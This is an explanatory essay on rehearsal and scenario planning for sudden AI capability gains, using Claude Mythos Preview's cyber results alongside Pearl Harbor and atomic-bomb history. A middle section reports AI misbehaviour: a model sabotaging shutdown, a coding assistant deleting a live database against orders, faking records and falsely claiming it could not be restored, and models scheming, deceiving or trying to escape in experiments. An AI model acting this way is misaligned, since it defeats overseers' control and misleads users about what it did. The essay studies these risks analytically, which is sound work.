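# Scenario Planning and Institutional Response to Surprising AI Capability Demonstrations

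## Background: the case for rehearsing

Organisations use scenario planning, tabletop exercises and drills to practise for events that have not happened yet. Defence analysts and an oil company developed scenario planning between the 1950s and the 1970s. AI companies and governments now rehearse for sudden gains in what AI systems can do. It is an open question whether an institution that has rehearsed such a gain responds better when the early signs of a real one appear.

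A case from the spring of 2026 shows what those signs can look like. While training a language model called Claude Mythos Preview, the AI company Anthropic saw early indications of unusually strong general abilities. Its staff began using a first version on 24 February. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report it published in April, testing then showed that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a software maker does not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and also found the model more capable than earlier ones. It could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when given explicit instructions and network access, whereas the best models two years earlier could barely finish beginner-level cyber tasks.

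That skill can help defenders patch software or attackers break into it. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

Nobody had scheduled the decision to withhold the model. Anthropic has a written policy on dangerous capabilities, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but a footnote in the system card states that withholding the model "does not stem from" the policy's requirements. In a LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, one participant concluded that the policy had failed to gate the release. Another replied that Anthropic might have seen a specific threat, separate from the danger of an overly powerful general intelligence, and limited the release for that reason. On either reading, the company decided what to do after it had seen the results. It may have chosen well, but the argument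 for rehearsal is that an institution shouldn't have to count on making a good decision at that point.

### Terms

A capability demonstration is a test, incident or publication showing that something the institution had not counted on is now possible. The browser exploits are an example. A warning is information that reaches an institution before the harm and would justify action if people there believed it. A report that a model can break into a web browser is a warning to the browser's maker if attackers do not have the model yet. If the maker first learns of the capability from a break-in, the break-in is a demonstration, but it comes too late to be a warning of that particular harm.

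Rehearsal here means scenario planning, tabletop exercises and drills. In scenario planning, people work through several different futures and test their plans against each, without forecasting which will occur. A ministry might ask whether its cyber defence budget makes sense if a few companies keep models like Mythos Preview to themselves, and then whether it still does if anyone can download one. A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which people in assigned roles decide how to respond to an unfolding fictional crisis. One person might play the minister and another the company's head of security, while every half hour the facilitator tells them how the crisis has worsened. In a drill, staff carry out a procedure instead of discussing it. They might cut off a running model's network access and time how long it takes.

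An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated capability or event appears. The observable condition meant to start the action is called the trigger. Anthropic has promised, for example, that if it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report, it will publish a discussion of how the new model changes the report's analysis. Such commitments usually appear in a frontier safety policy, a document in which an AI company links dangerous capabilities of its most advanced models to required safeguards. Even with a written trigger, someone must judge whether it has been met. One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for instance, concerns AI systems that speed up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed this threshold, but said it was less confident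 in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### From sign to action

The response chain consists of the four steps between a sign and an action: noticing the sign, recognising what it means, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision.

Noticing concerning AI behaviour can be harder than it sounds. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review of whether the model behaved as intended, the first time it had done so. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after the review, when staff were using the model under monitoring. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its authorised limits and its operators cannot stop or correct it. A company that stopped looking after the review would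 have missed this behaviour.

Anthropic first had to recognise that a result on a security test had consequences for everyone who runs the software. It then chose a restricted release, although no rule called for one. To carry out that decision, it had to find partners and agree terms limiting what they could do with the model.

A response can fail at any of these points, so improving only one has a limited effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The whole response then succeeds about 41 per cent of the time, and an exercise that raises one step to 95 per cent raises the total only to about 49 per cent. Real steps are not independent, but if no one at an agency has the authority to decide, training its analysts to spot signs sooner will barely change the outcome.

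### Where scenario planning came from

*Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) traces scenario planning to the French government, the US military and the RAND Corporation, an American defence research organisation, in the 1950s. Its best-known originator is Herman Kahn, then a young analyst at RAND. *The man who saw the future*, Art Kleiner's profile in strategy+business, dates its beginnings slightly earlier, to the late 1940s, when Kahn started telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Leo Rosten, one of Kahn's acquaintances from the film business, suggested calling the stories "scenarios".

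*The Use of Scenarios*, an undated text from the Hudson Institute, defines a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to the situation in question. One use it lists is as an artificial case history where real cases are scarce. Nuclear strategists had no war between two nuclear powers to study. People who plan for advanced AI have much the same problem, which is probably their best reason for using scenarios.

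The method reached business through Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the company's scenario archives, records that Wack and his colleague Ted Newland took part in an exercise that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute in 1967. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) described his first attempt, at Shell's French company. He combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market, to get four futures. The result disappointed him because combining obvious uncertainties produced only obvious, conflicting strategies. Shell still tried scenarios experimentally in 1971, alongside a planning system that looked six years ahead, and recommended them throughout the group in 1973, the year of the oil shock that made them famous.

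Wack wanted planners to separate what was already settled from what was still open, rather than use the simple grid. His example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows that the rain has fallen also knows that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, and at Allahabad and then Benares some days later, because the cause has already occurred. A planner works out as many such consequences as possible and builds the different scenarios around what remains uncertain.

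Wack also changed the meaning of "scenario." Millett (2014) explains in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* that Kahn used the word for a path from the present to the future, while Wack at Shell and Ian Wilson at General Electric used it for alternative end states, regardless of the steps that led to them. Unlike Wack's team, Wilson's attached rough probabilities to its futures.

### Scenarios and forecasts

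A forecaster names the future that looks most likely and can be scored on it later, while a scenario planner describes several futures and asks what the organisation would wish it had done in each. Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers insisted that Shell's scenarios were never really about prediction (Harvard Business Review, 2013). The sociologist Daniel Bell, quoted in American Scientist (1998), had similarly described Kahn's work on the year 2000 as a sketch of alternative futures that would follow from different choices.

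Wack objected to forecasts because they are usually right, so people come to rely on them, but they fail at turning points, when an accurate forecast would be most useful. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent American forecasters was that the economy would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 per cent.

AI forecasts have not been especially good even in ordinary times. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, cites a 2019 forecasting tournament on AI progress in which predictions on the site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance, though it also mentions a more favorable analysis. The group recommends testing each strategy against several plausible futures. One of its examples combines three timelines for artificial general intelligence, or AGI (business as usual, about twenty years, about five years), with three levels of difficulty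 in making such systems safe, giving nine scenarios. The combinations matter because someone who thinks a later arrival is safer in general might prefer an early one if safety turned out to be easy.

Few plans will do well in all nine scenarios. Convergence Analysis accepts that planners must then judge which scenarios are more likely, which is itself forecasting. It therefore recommends using scenarios alongside forecasts, partly to identify which questions are worth forecasting.

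### How practice might help

There are several routes by which a rehearsal could improve a later response, and they ask quite different things of the people involved.

The most discussed benefit of rehearsing is faster recognition. *Scenario planning*, a LessWrong post, describes planners choosing early indicators for each scenario, so that when the indicators appear, people know which scenario they are in and can act quickly. The post notes that this depends on having picked the right indicators.

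An institution can also make decisions beforehand, while there is time to argue about them. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East compares this with the rules for long flights by twin-engine aircraft. Airlines give up the shortest route so that an airport is always within reach if one engine fails. They take the longer route on every flight, although both engines keep running on the great majority of them. Preparing for a sudden AI capability has the same drawback, because it takes staff time and delays releases even in years when nothing happens.

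A more modest benefit of rehearsing is that participants get to know each other. Someone at an AI company who has met the responsible official knows whom to call outside working hours, and the official has some idea of whether the caller is prone to panic. Participants can also find gaps. During a drill, a company may discover that only one engineer can revoke access to a model and that she is on leave, and it can then train a second. Finally, an exercise may produce proposals that are ready for use, such as a draft emergency order or an agreed text for sharing test results. Officials who want to act quickly after a shock will tend to use whatever is already written.

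Some of these benefits last longer than others. The ability to recognize a situation fades as people forget the drill, and is lost when they change jobs. If the drill leads an institution to give a second engineer the right permissions, that backup is still in place a year later, whether or not anyone remembers the drill. But such fixes depend on someone doing the follow-up work, and an exercise can produce a long list of gaps that no one repairs.

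### The argument in five premises

The claim that institutions should rehearse sudden gains in AI capability rests on five premises:

1. A recognisable warning arrives in time for someone to act on it.
2. Institutions fail to act on warnings partly for reasons that practice can remove.
3. Rehearsal changes people's judgment, the institution's plans, or who has the authority to act.
4. The change lasts, and it carries over to an event unlike the one in the rehearsal.
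5. The changed response is better than the one the institution would have made anyway.

The claim depends on all five conditions. If no warning comes in time, a rehearsed institution may still clean up faster after the harm, which would be useful but supports only a weaker claim. If companies ignore warnings because acting on them would cost too much money, rehearsal addresses the wrong problem, because the managers already understand the danger and have reasons to carry on.

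The main difficulty with the evidence is showing that a change in opinions or plans leads to a change in a later response. Wack's 1972 presentations held the attention of Shell's managers, and he thought he had won many of them over. A questionnaire at the end of those meetings would have recorded a success, but in the following months no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard.

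The opposite mistake is to credit a rehearsal with a change that had other causes. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study of NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a planning team wrote three scenarios for a twenty-year strategy, including one in which the centre linked NASA with commercial and foreign partners. At a retreat in 2006, the centre's leaders, many of whom thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, rejected the scenarios and wrote their own. The centre still adopted much of the partnership idea in time, and the study attributes this to the scenario work. That may be right, but commercial spaceflight also became real in those years and would have pushed NASA towards partnerships anyway. The study's lead researcher had spent more than three decades inside the agency, which helps in reconstructing who said what but cannot show what the centre would have done without the scenarios.

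It is even harder to show that rehearsal helps with an unfamiliar event. The Hudson Institute text concedes that scenarios may be of little or no help with possibilities they leave out. A team that has practised for a stolen model may respond faster when a model turns out to be good at breaking into browsers, because it knows whom to call and has already argued about who decides. But it may also waste a day investigating the event as a theft.

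A lasting change in how people respond is not necessarily an improvement. People who have practised halting a release may halt more releases, including some after false alarms (warnings not followed by harm, even if acting on them was reasonable). Judging whether they did better requires comparing them with an unrehearsed institution that had the same information at the same time.

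## When a capability demonstration counts as a warning

The case for rehearsal depends on a recognisable warning arriving while someone can still act on it. People usually check for such warnings by looking back from a disaster for signs. This check is too easy to pass, because there were nearly always some signs.

### Signal and noise

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the RAND historian Roberta Wohlstetter distinguished signals, which are evidence of a particular danger, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading material around them. She argued that before the Japanese attack in 1941, American officials had plenty of signals but even more noise, and no reliable way to tell them apart.

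An analyst may have 200 reports on her desk that together support a dozen different futures. Five of them point to the disaster that later happens. Afterwards, an investigator has only one outcome to explain, so he can pick out those five and ignore the other 195. The five look obvious to him because he already knows what to look for.

Companies regularly announce record test scores, and researchers keep publishing examples of models that lie or cheat in experiments. If something goes badly wrong in 2028, one of these results will look like the sign everyone missed. To judge fairly the people who missed it, an investigator would also have to count the similar results that led to nothing.

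### How probable the danger must be

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government office examines 1,000 surprising AI results, of which 20, or 2 per cent, reveal a real danger. Its tests raise an alarm for 80 per cent of the dangerous results and 10 per cent of the harmless ones, which makes 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones. Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or about 14 per cent, are correct. Most alarms are false, even though the tests catch most of the dangers, because harmless results are so much more common.

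Whether a 14 per cent chance of danger justifies acting depends on the stakes. A simple rule is to act if the probability of danger times the avoidable loss exceeds the cost of acting. If the loss is twenty times the cost, the office should act when the probability exceeds 5 per cent. The 2 per cent chance before the alarm was too low, but the office should act after it, even though about 86 per cent of such alarms are false. If acting costs one unit, responding to all 114 alarms costs 114 units and prevents 16 losses of 20 units each, or 320 units in total.

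Given the information it had, the office was right to intervene every time. But an auditor who looked only at outcomes would find 98 unnecessary interventions and might conclude that the office panics easily. Its own staff might come to agree and stop taking alarms seriously.

The rule counts only the loss that acting can still prevent. If the alarm comes so late that acting would prevent just a quarter of the loss, the avoidable loss falls to five times the cost of acting and the threshold rises to 20 per cent. The alarm's 14 per cent chance of being correct is then too low to justify the same action.

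The starting probability matters just as much. If only 0.5 per cent of surprising results were dangerous, an alarm would raise the chance of danger to about 4 per cent, which is below the 5 per cent threshold. Two officials who agree about the tests, the costs and the possible loss can therefore still disagree about what to do, because they start from different probabilities. Such disagreements are probably common with advanced AI, since there is no long record of past disasters to base an estimate on.

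If a second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, a second alarm raises the chance of real danger from 14 to about 57 per cent. That is a good reason for a government to run its own tests on a company's model. But a second test also takes time, and if both sets of testers make the same mistaken assumption, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

### Measuring surprise

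People do not reliably remember what they expected, so it is hard to establish after a demonstration how surprising it was. Expectations recorded beforehand are better evidence.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has such a record for cyber skills. It estimates how long each task in a set would take a human expert, then calculates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model would complete 80 per cent of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, and had revised the figure to 4.7 months by February 2026. The horizon grows almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond both trends.

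AISI could not say exactly how far beyond the trend the two models were. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited the amount of text it could process. A model that passes the hardest tasks every time might be slightly better than the test can measure, or much better. AISI also said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI had fitted the trend to past results and did not offer it as a prediction, so the comparison shows that the models departed from the earlier pattern, not that a forecast failed.

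The institute's other tests show more clearly what changed. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73 per cent success rate on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours, the model averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version that AISI tested finished it in 6 of 10. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off security alerts. The results are therefore a strong warning for organisations with weak security, but much less certain evidence of a threat to well-defended ones.

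Surprise can also be measured by how many months ahead of trend a model is. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about 7 months ahead, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. If a capability arrives seven months early, a hospital that had planned to replace its old software by the end of the year could lose all the time it expected to have.

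Sceptics had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that some of them had seen results for an early version of the model, and that several of the tests were too easy to separate the two. However, it agreed that the evidence on finding new flaws was mixed, and that the large jump was in exploiting known ones. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with the same funding. In curl, which had been heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

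Forecasts from a panel allow a stricter test, because the panellists commit to a number. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) about AI models' time horizons on software tasks, as measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80 per cent reliability was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR added a version of Mythos Preview with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

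More than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by December appeared within three weeks. The panel was roughly right about the size of the increase, at least up to that point, but wrong about its timing. That mistake is harder to excuse because Anthropic had announced the model two weeks before the survey opened.

The panel's longer-range forecasts look more likely to prove too slow. The median expert expected a model to manage eight-hour tasks at the same reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. AISI calculates from METR's results that the horizon has been doubling about every 4.2 months. At that rate, models would reach eight hours before the end of 2026. The trend may not continue, but an agency that had adopted the experts' date would be planning for much slower progress than the recent data suggest.

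A forecast is more useful for judging whether a demonstration is a warning if it includes a range. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a METR researcher revisits a 14 January forecast of how long the software tasks that models complete half the time would be by the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40. In February, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and the researcher concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative. That measurement had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wider than the forecast's range. The researcher therefore relied partly on simpler evidence, such as the model solving 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time.

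Surprises can go in either direction. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a contest to predict AI progress in 2025. Scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, rose faster than the combined forecast, while public attention to AI rose more slowly than forecast. Two participants also overestimated progress on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. An institution that records only the results that exceed its expectations will think the world is more alarming than it is.

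### Choosing the signs in advance

Forecasts work well for skills that testers can score. Loss of control is harder to track this way, because it concerns what a model does when it should be doing something else. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) borrow a method from Cold War intelligence. Analysts listed what an enemy would probably do before an attack, such as moving forces or building up equipment, and then watched for it. They tried to decide in advance what would count as a signal rather than noise, in Wohlstetter's terms. An item on the list is an indicator, and evidence that it is happening is an indication.

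The report proposes seven indicators. One is scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal the model's developers did not intend while appearing to comply. Others include deception, which means systematically giving people false beliefs, and manipulation, which means exploiting vulnerable users or the people operating the model. Self-preserving behaviour includes avoiding shutdown or hiding errors to escape correction. Unauthorised resource acquisition means obtaining access, permissions or data beyond the limits set for the model.

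The remaining two can look like ordinary faults. In goal misgeneralisation, a model learns the wrong goal in training and pursues it competently. A chatbot that earns high ratings for pleasing users, for example, may learn to agree with them even when they are dangerously mistaken. Model and behaviour drift is a gradual weakening of safe behaviour after release.

Some of these are much easier to observe than others. A model that acquires resources without permission may leave unusual network connections or permission requests that its operators can find. A model that schemes well will usually look the same as one that isn't scheming. Even a clear observation can be hard to interpret. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions that shutdown took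 priority made sabotage less common, though some models still did it. This suggests that the wording of the task explains some of the behaviour but not all of it.

The report combines the indicators into warning levels. At level 0 nobody has observed any of them, and at level 1 they appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in products that people use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across several products. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has broken down. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma describes the step from level 3 to level 4 as the point where people may no longer be able to reverse what is happening.

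It isn't always clear how to apply the levels. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database after its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the incident as isolated and quickly contained, which suggests level 2. But they also link this kind of behaviour to three indicators, and the case involved concealment and real damage. These are all features of level 4, though the fact that the data could be restored would keep the incident at the lower level. An agency using the scheme would want to decide beforehand how to classify such cases. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say which level they think applies today.

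They argue that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. Under the cost rule, a 5 per cent chance justifies any response that costs less than a twentieth of the loss it would avoid. Better monitoring should easily meet that threshold. Stopping the development of more powerful AI would cost far more, so justifying it would require a higher probability or an enormous loss.

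### What makes a warning shot work

Some people believe that the loss would be enormous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an immediate halt to work on more capable general AI, because it expects AI smarter than all humans to kill everyone. Many others are waiting for a warning shot, an event, often with limited harm, that shows a much larger danger and could prompt action against it. Writers who share MIRI's position have set out eight criteria that such an event would need to meet:

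1. Likely: there is a realistic chance that it will happen.
2. Timely: it happens while prevention is still possible.
3. Visceral: it makes a strong impression on people.
4. Sudden: it happens quickly enough that people do not get used to it.
5. Unexpected: it contradicts what the audience believed before.
6. Attribution: people believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did.
7. Backlash: it turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more.
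8. Response availability: a worked-out policy already exists, with supporters who are in a position to promote it.

The US military has adopted AI gradually. It began developing its Maven Smart System, which uses AI to analyse sensor data, in 2017, and an estimated 80,000 personnel now use the system. Vision models made targeting about ten times faster, and language models have since made it about five times faster again. The change has already happened, and nobody doubts that AI is responsible. But much of it is secret, it has taken most of a decade, and each step was a modest extension of the one before. Backlash is also improbable, because an army that finds AI useful will want more of it, especially if a rival catches up.

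A pandemic that someone created with the help of AI would be sudden and would shock almost everybody, but it could still fail as a warning shot. Scientists have not settled the origin of Covid-19, and showing that a chatbot helped to design a virus would be even harder. The company might not have kept the conversations, or the culprit might have divided the work among several models. Governments would also be busy with the emergency while AI development continued. And if AI then helped to develop a vaccine, many people would conclude that the world needed more AI.

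In both cases, meeting the eighth criterion depends on somebody having prepared the policy before the event, which a rehearsal could help with. Rehearsal also makes the event less unexpected, which works against the fifth criterion. That probably matters little, since people who have practised should need less of a shock to act.

The seventh criterion reflects these writers' desire for a halt, but a narrower response doesn't require it. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview without anyone first having to turn against AI, and a software company can fix a flaw while remaining enthusiastic about the technology that found it.

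*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more pessimistic. Around 2010, some people thought the world would pay attention if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in experiments, and the response has been "a collective shrug". Each case had an explanation, usually that the test was artificial or the behaviour was rare. On this view, slightly more competent attempts will seem like old news. People may also draw the wrong lesson from an AI weak enough to fail visibly, because its developer can say that a smarter model would not have made the mistake.

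The same essay compares AI with Apollo 1, the spacecraft in which three astronauts died in a fire in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the craft well enough to identify the probable causes and change the design. AI companies usually cannot trace a model's bad behaviour to its source, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. If that is right, a company could believe a warning but not know what to repair. It could still restrict or withdraw the model without knowing the cause.

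Others in AI safety think demonstrated failures will persuade institutions where abstract arguments do not. A minister can seldom justify expensive rules against a theoretical and supposedly improbable danger, but can much more easily defend a response to something that has already gone wrong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly wrote that much stronger action might become necessary, but would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. People who hold this view also expect more partial failures than early theorists did. Current models are very good at some things and poor at others, so a model may begin something harmful that it cannot finish.

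Mythos Preview gives this view some support. Anthropic withheld a commercial product because of test results alone, with no victims. But this warning was unusually easy to recognize, because testers could score the skill and compare it with earlier models, and it was obvious who needed to know. All of these conditions might be absent in a gradual loss of control.

If only failures persuade people, those who are already worried have a reason to exaggerate weak ones. Some people in the field fear that they will lose their credibility this way. In the earlier example, if exaggeration raised the false-alarm rate from 10 to 35 per cent, there would be 343 false alarms and 16 correct ones. The chance that an alarm was correct would fall to about 4.5 per cent, and the office would be right to ignore it.

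## Warnings that were received and not acted on

An accurate warning can reach the right people in time and still change nothing. When that happens, it matters which step of the response chain failed.

### Pearl Harbor

Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, on Sunday 7 December 1941. The US Navy had practised a similar attack in an exercise on Sunday 7 February 1932, when Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell brought two carriers close to Oahu in bad weather and launched about 150 aircraft before dawn. The aircraft met little opposition.

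In the popular account, the navy proved in an exercise that Pearl Harbor was vulnerable and then refused to believe it. American Heritage's *Early Warning* (2026) describes a few admirals who favored air power losing the argument to a majority who trusted in battleships. The exercise's umpires doubted that carriers could attack a strongly defended Oahu without risking serious damage. War Room's *Foreshadow in the Pacific*, from the US Army War College, similarly recounts how the umpires imposed heavy losses on the attackers and played down the damage on shore.

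Yarnell's account, the United States Fleet's *Operations of the BLUE Air Force in Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* (1932), supports only part of this. He thought the umpires were wrong and that his aircraft would have wrecked the hangars at two main airfields. But he listed the raid's targets as airfields, barracks and depots, not ships. He also pointed out that a peacetime exercise demonstrates movement and timing, but people have to estimate the damage. Submarines found both carriers while they were recovering their aircraft. By the end of the exercise, the umpires had judged one carrier 70 per cent damaged and only 23 aircraft fit to fly.

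Yarnell thought an enemy was more likely to fly from bases on the outlying islands than to copy him, because he doubted any country would have enough carriers to risk them against shore defences. In 1941, American officers in Hawaii believed Japan had eight carriers.

A much clearer demonstration came in November 1940, when British aircraft torpedoed Italian battleships in the harbour at Taranto. Within days, Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, connected the attack to the safety of the American fleet in Hawaii. *Pearl Harbor Attack*, the report of the later congressional inquiry, quotes his letter of 22 November, in which he wrote that his concern for the fleet, "already great, has become even greater."

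The obvious protection was anti-torpedo nets. On 15 February 1941, Stark wrote to the fleet's commander, Admiral Husband Kimmel, to ask for his view of them (Office of the Chief of Naval Operations, *Anti-torpedo baffles for protection against torpedo plane attacks, Pearl Harbor*, 1941). But he also told Kimmel to assume that aircraft needed at least 75 feet of water to drop torpedoes successfully. The British had dropped theirs at Taranto in 84 to 90 feet, and Pearl Harbor was about 45 feet deep. The available nets were also heavy and slow to lay, and the harbour was crowded. In a reply with the same title, Kimmel (1941) recommended waiting until someone developed a lighter net.

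Stark's letter contained a clue that the 75-foot figure was wrong. He mentioned that the French had surrounded their battleship Richelieu with double nets at Dakar, although the water there was very shallow. In July 1940, British aircraft had attacked the ship with torpedoes in about 42 feet of water.

Stark's office corrected the figure on 13 June, in *Anti-torpedo baffles for protection against torpedo plane attacks* (1941). American and British torpedoes could now run well after much shallower dives, so commanders could not assume that any large ship at anchor was safe. But the letter also called an attack in 60 feet or more of water "much more likely", which could easily reassure an admiral with 45 feet. Kimmel's command received a copy, but the battleships still had no nets in December.

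The Japanese navy drew a different conclusion from Taranto. Correll (2017) explains that Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto was already considering a strike on Pearl Harbor, and that the British raid confirmed it was feasible. Whereas the Americans had asked whether existing torpedoes would work there, his navy began modifying torpedoes for shallow water early in 1941.

The commanders in Hawaii foresaw an air attack. On 31 March 1941, Major General Frederick Martin of the Hawaiian Air Force and Rear Admiral Patrick Bellinger of the Naval Base Defense Air Force signed the *Joint estimate covering Joint Army and Navy air action* (1941). They judged that the most likely and most dangerous form of attack on Oahu would be an air attack, probably launched from carriers less than 300 miles away, and that an attack at dawn would have a high probability of complete surprise.

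Martin and Bellinger wanted daily patrols in every direction to detect the carriers. They had the aircraft and crews to keep this up for only a very short time, so they proposed to start only if other intelligence showed that a raid was probable within narrow time limits. But they also warned in the same document that Japanese ships might arrive without any notice from intelligence. In effect, they had made an if-then commitment knowing that its trigger might never occur.

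At the highest level of aircraft readiness, fighters could be in the air within four minutes, but crews could not sustain this for long. Any of the top three levels would also disrupt the training of new crews.

On 27 November, Washington sent Kimmel what it called a war warning. The message named the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo among the possible targets, but not Hawaii. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 066*, the fleet held about a dozen major air attack drills between March and November. On the morning of the attack, a radar operator saw aircraft 130 miles to the north at least half an hour before they arrived. A report reproduced in the Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack's *Hearings* describes how he told a junior officer, who assumed that the planes were American.

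Kimmel testified in 1944 that no intelligence had given him reason to expect an air attack. In *Critical Period*, the army's board of inquiry contrasted this with the agreements he had signed, which treated such an attack as the main concern. Both can be true, since he knew what form an attack would take but not that one was coming that week. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* recounts that in 1946 the congressional inquiry partly blamed a lack of imagination. That explanation fits the nets and the radar contact, where people failed to recognise the significance of the information they had, but not the patrols. Martin and Bellinger had imagined the attack quite accurately but lacked the resources to guard against it every day.

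### The atomic bomb in London and Washington

Britain and the United States had similar evidence in 1941 that an atomic bomb was possible, but their committees handled it very differently. Much of it went back to Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), they calculated that about a pound of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would be enough for a bomb as powerful as 1,000 tons of dynamite.

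Frisch and Peierls had done no direct experiments, but their 1940 memorandum on a uranium bomb made the warning unusually easy to assess. It identified the amount of uranium needed as the one uncertain number and explained how to settle it by separating a small sample. It suggested ways to find out whether Germany was working on a bomb, such as tracking German uranium purchases and the whereabouts of the chemist Klaus Clusius. It also recommended that Britain start production at once, because shelters would be useless and building a bomb as a counter-threat would take too long if Britain waited until Germany had one.

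Their colleague Mark Oliphant sent the memorandum to Henry Tizard, who led a government committee on the science of air warfare. Tizard was sceptical but asked the physicist George Thomson to convene a group to investigate. Frisch and Peierls could not join because they were refugees, though Thomson made them consultants (American Nuclear Society, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*). The group, later codenamed MAUD, first met on 10 April 1940, within weeks of the memorandum.

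By July 1941 the MAUD Committee had a draft report. According to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, the committee estimated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235, more than twenty times what Frisch and Peierls had thought, but that existing aircraft could still carry it and it could be ready in about two years. The committee wrongly dismissed plutonium, which the Americans later used in the Nagasaki bomb, but it was right that a bomb could be built in time to affect the war.

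The United States had started earlier. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, records that President Roosevelt's Advisory Committee on Uranium first met on 21 October 1939, about five months before Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum. Lyman Briggs, director of the Bureau of Standards, chaired the committee. The British sent him the MAUD committee's minutes and reports and heard almost nothing back.

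In late August 1941, Oliphant flew to the United States to find out why. In the Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, he recalls being "amazed and distressed" to learn that Briggs had put the papers in his safe without showing them to his own committee. Oliphant turned to the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who helped get his message to Vannevar Bush, head of the government's new Office of Scientific Research and Development.

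This story gives Briggs's safe too much importance. Briggs kept the evidence from his committee, but the Department of Energy's history shows that Bush had already received a draft of the MAUD report in July, through an American liaison office in London. Bush and his colleague James Conant went to work on it immediately. Oliphant did not bring Bush the news, though he probably added urgency and won over scientists whom Bush respected.

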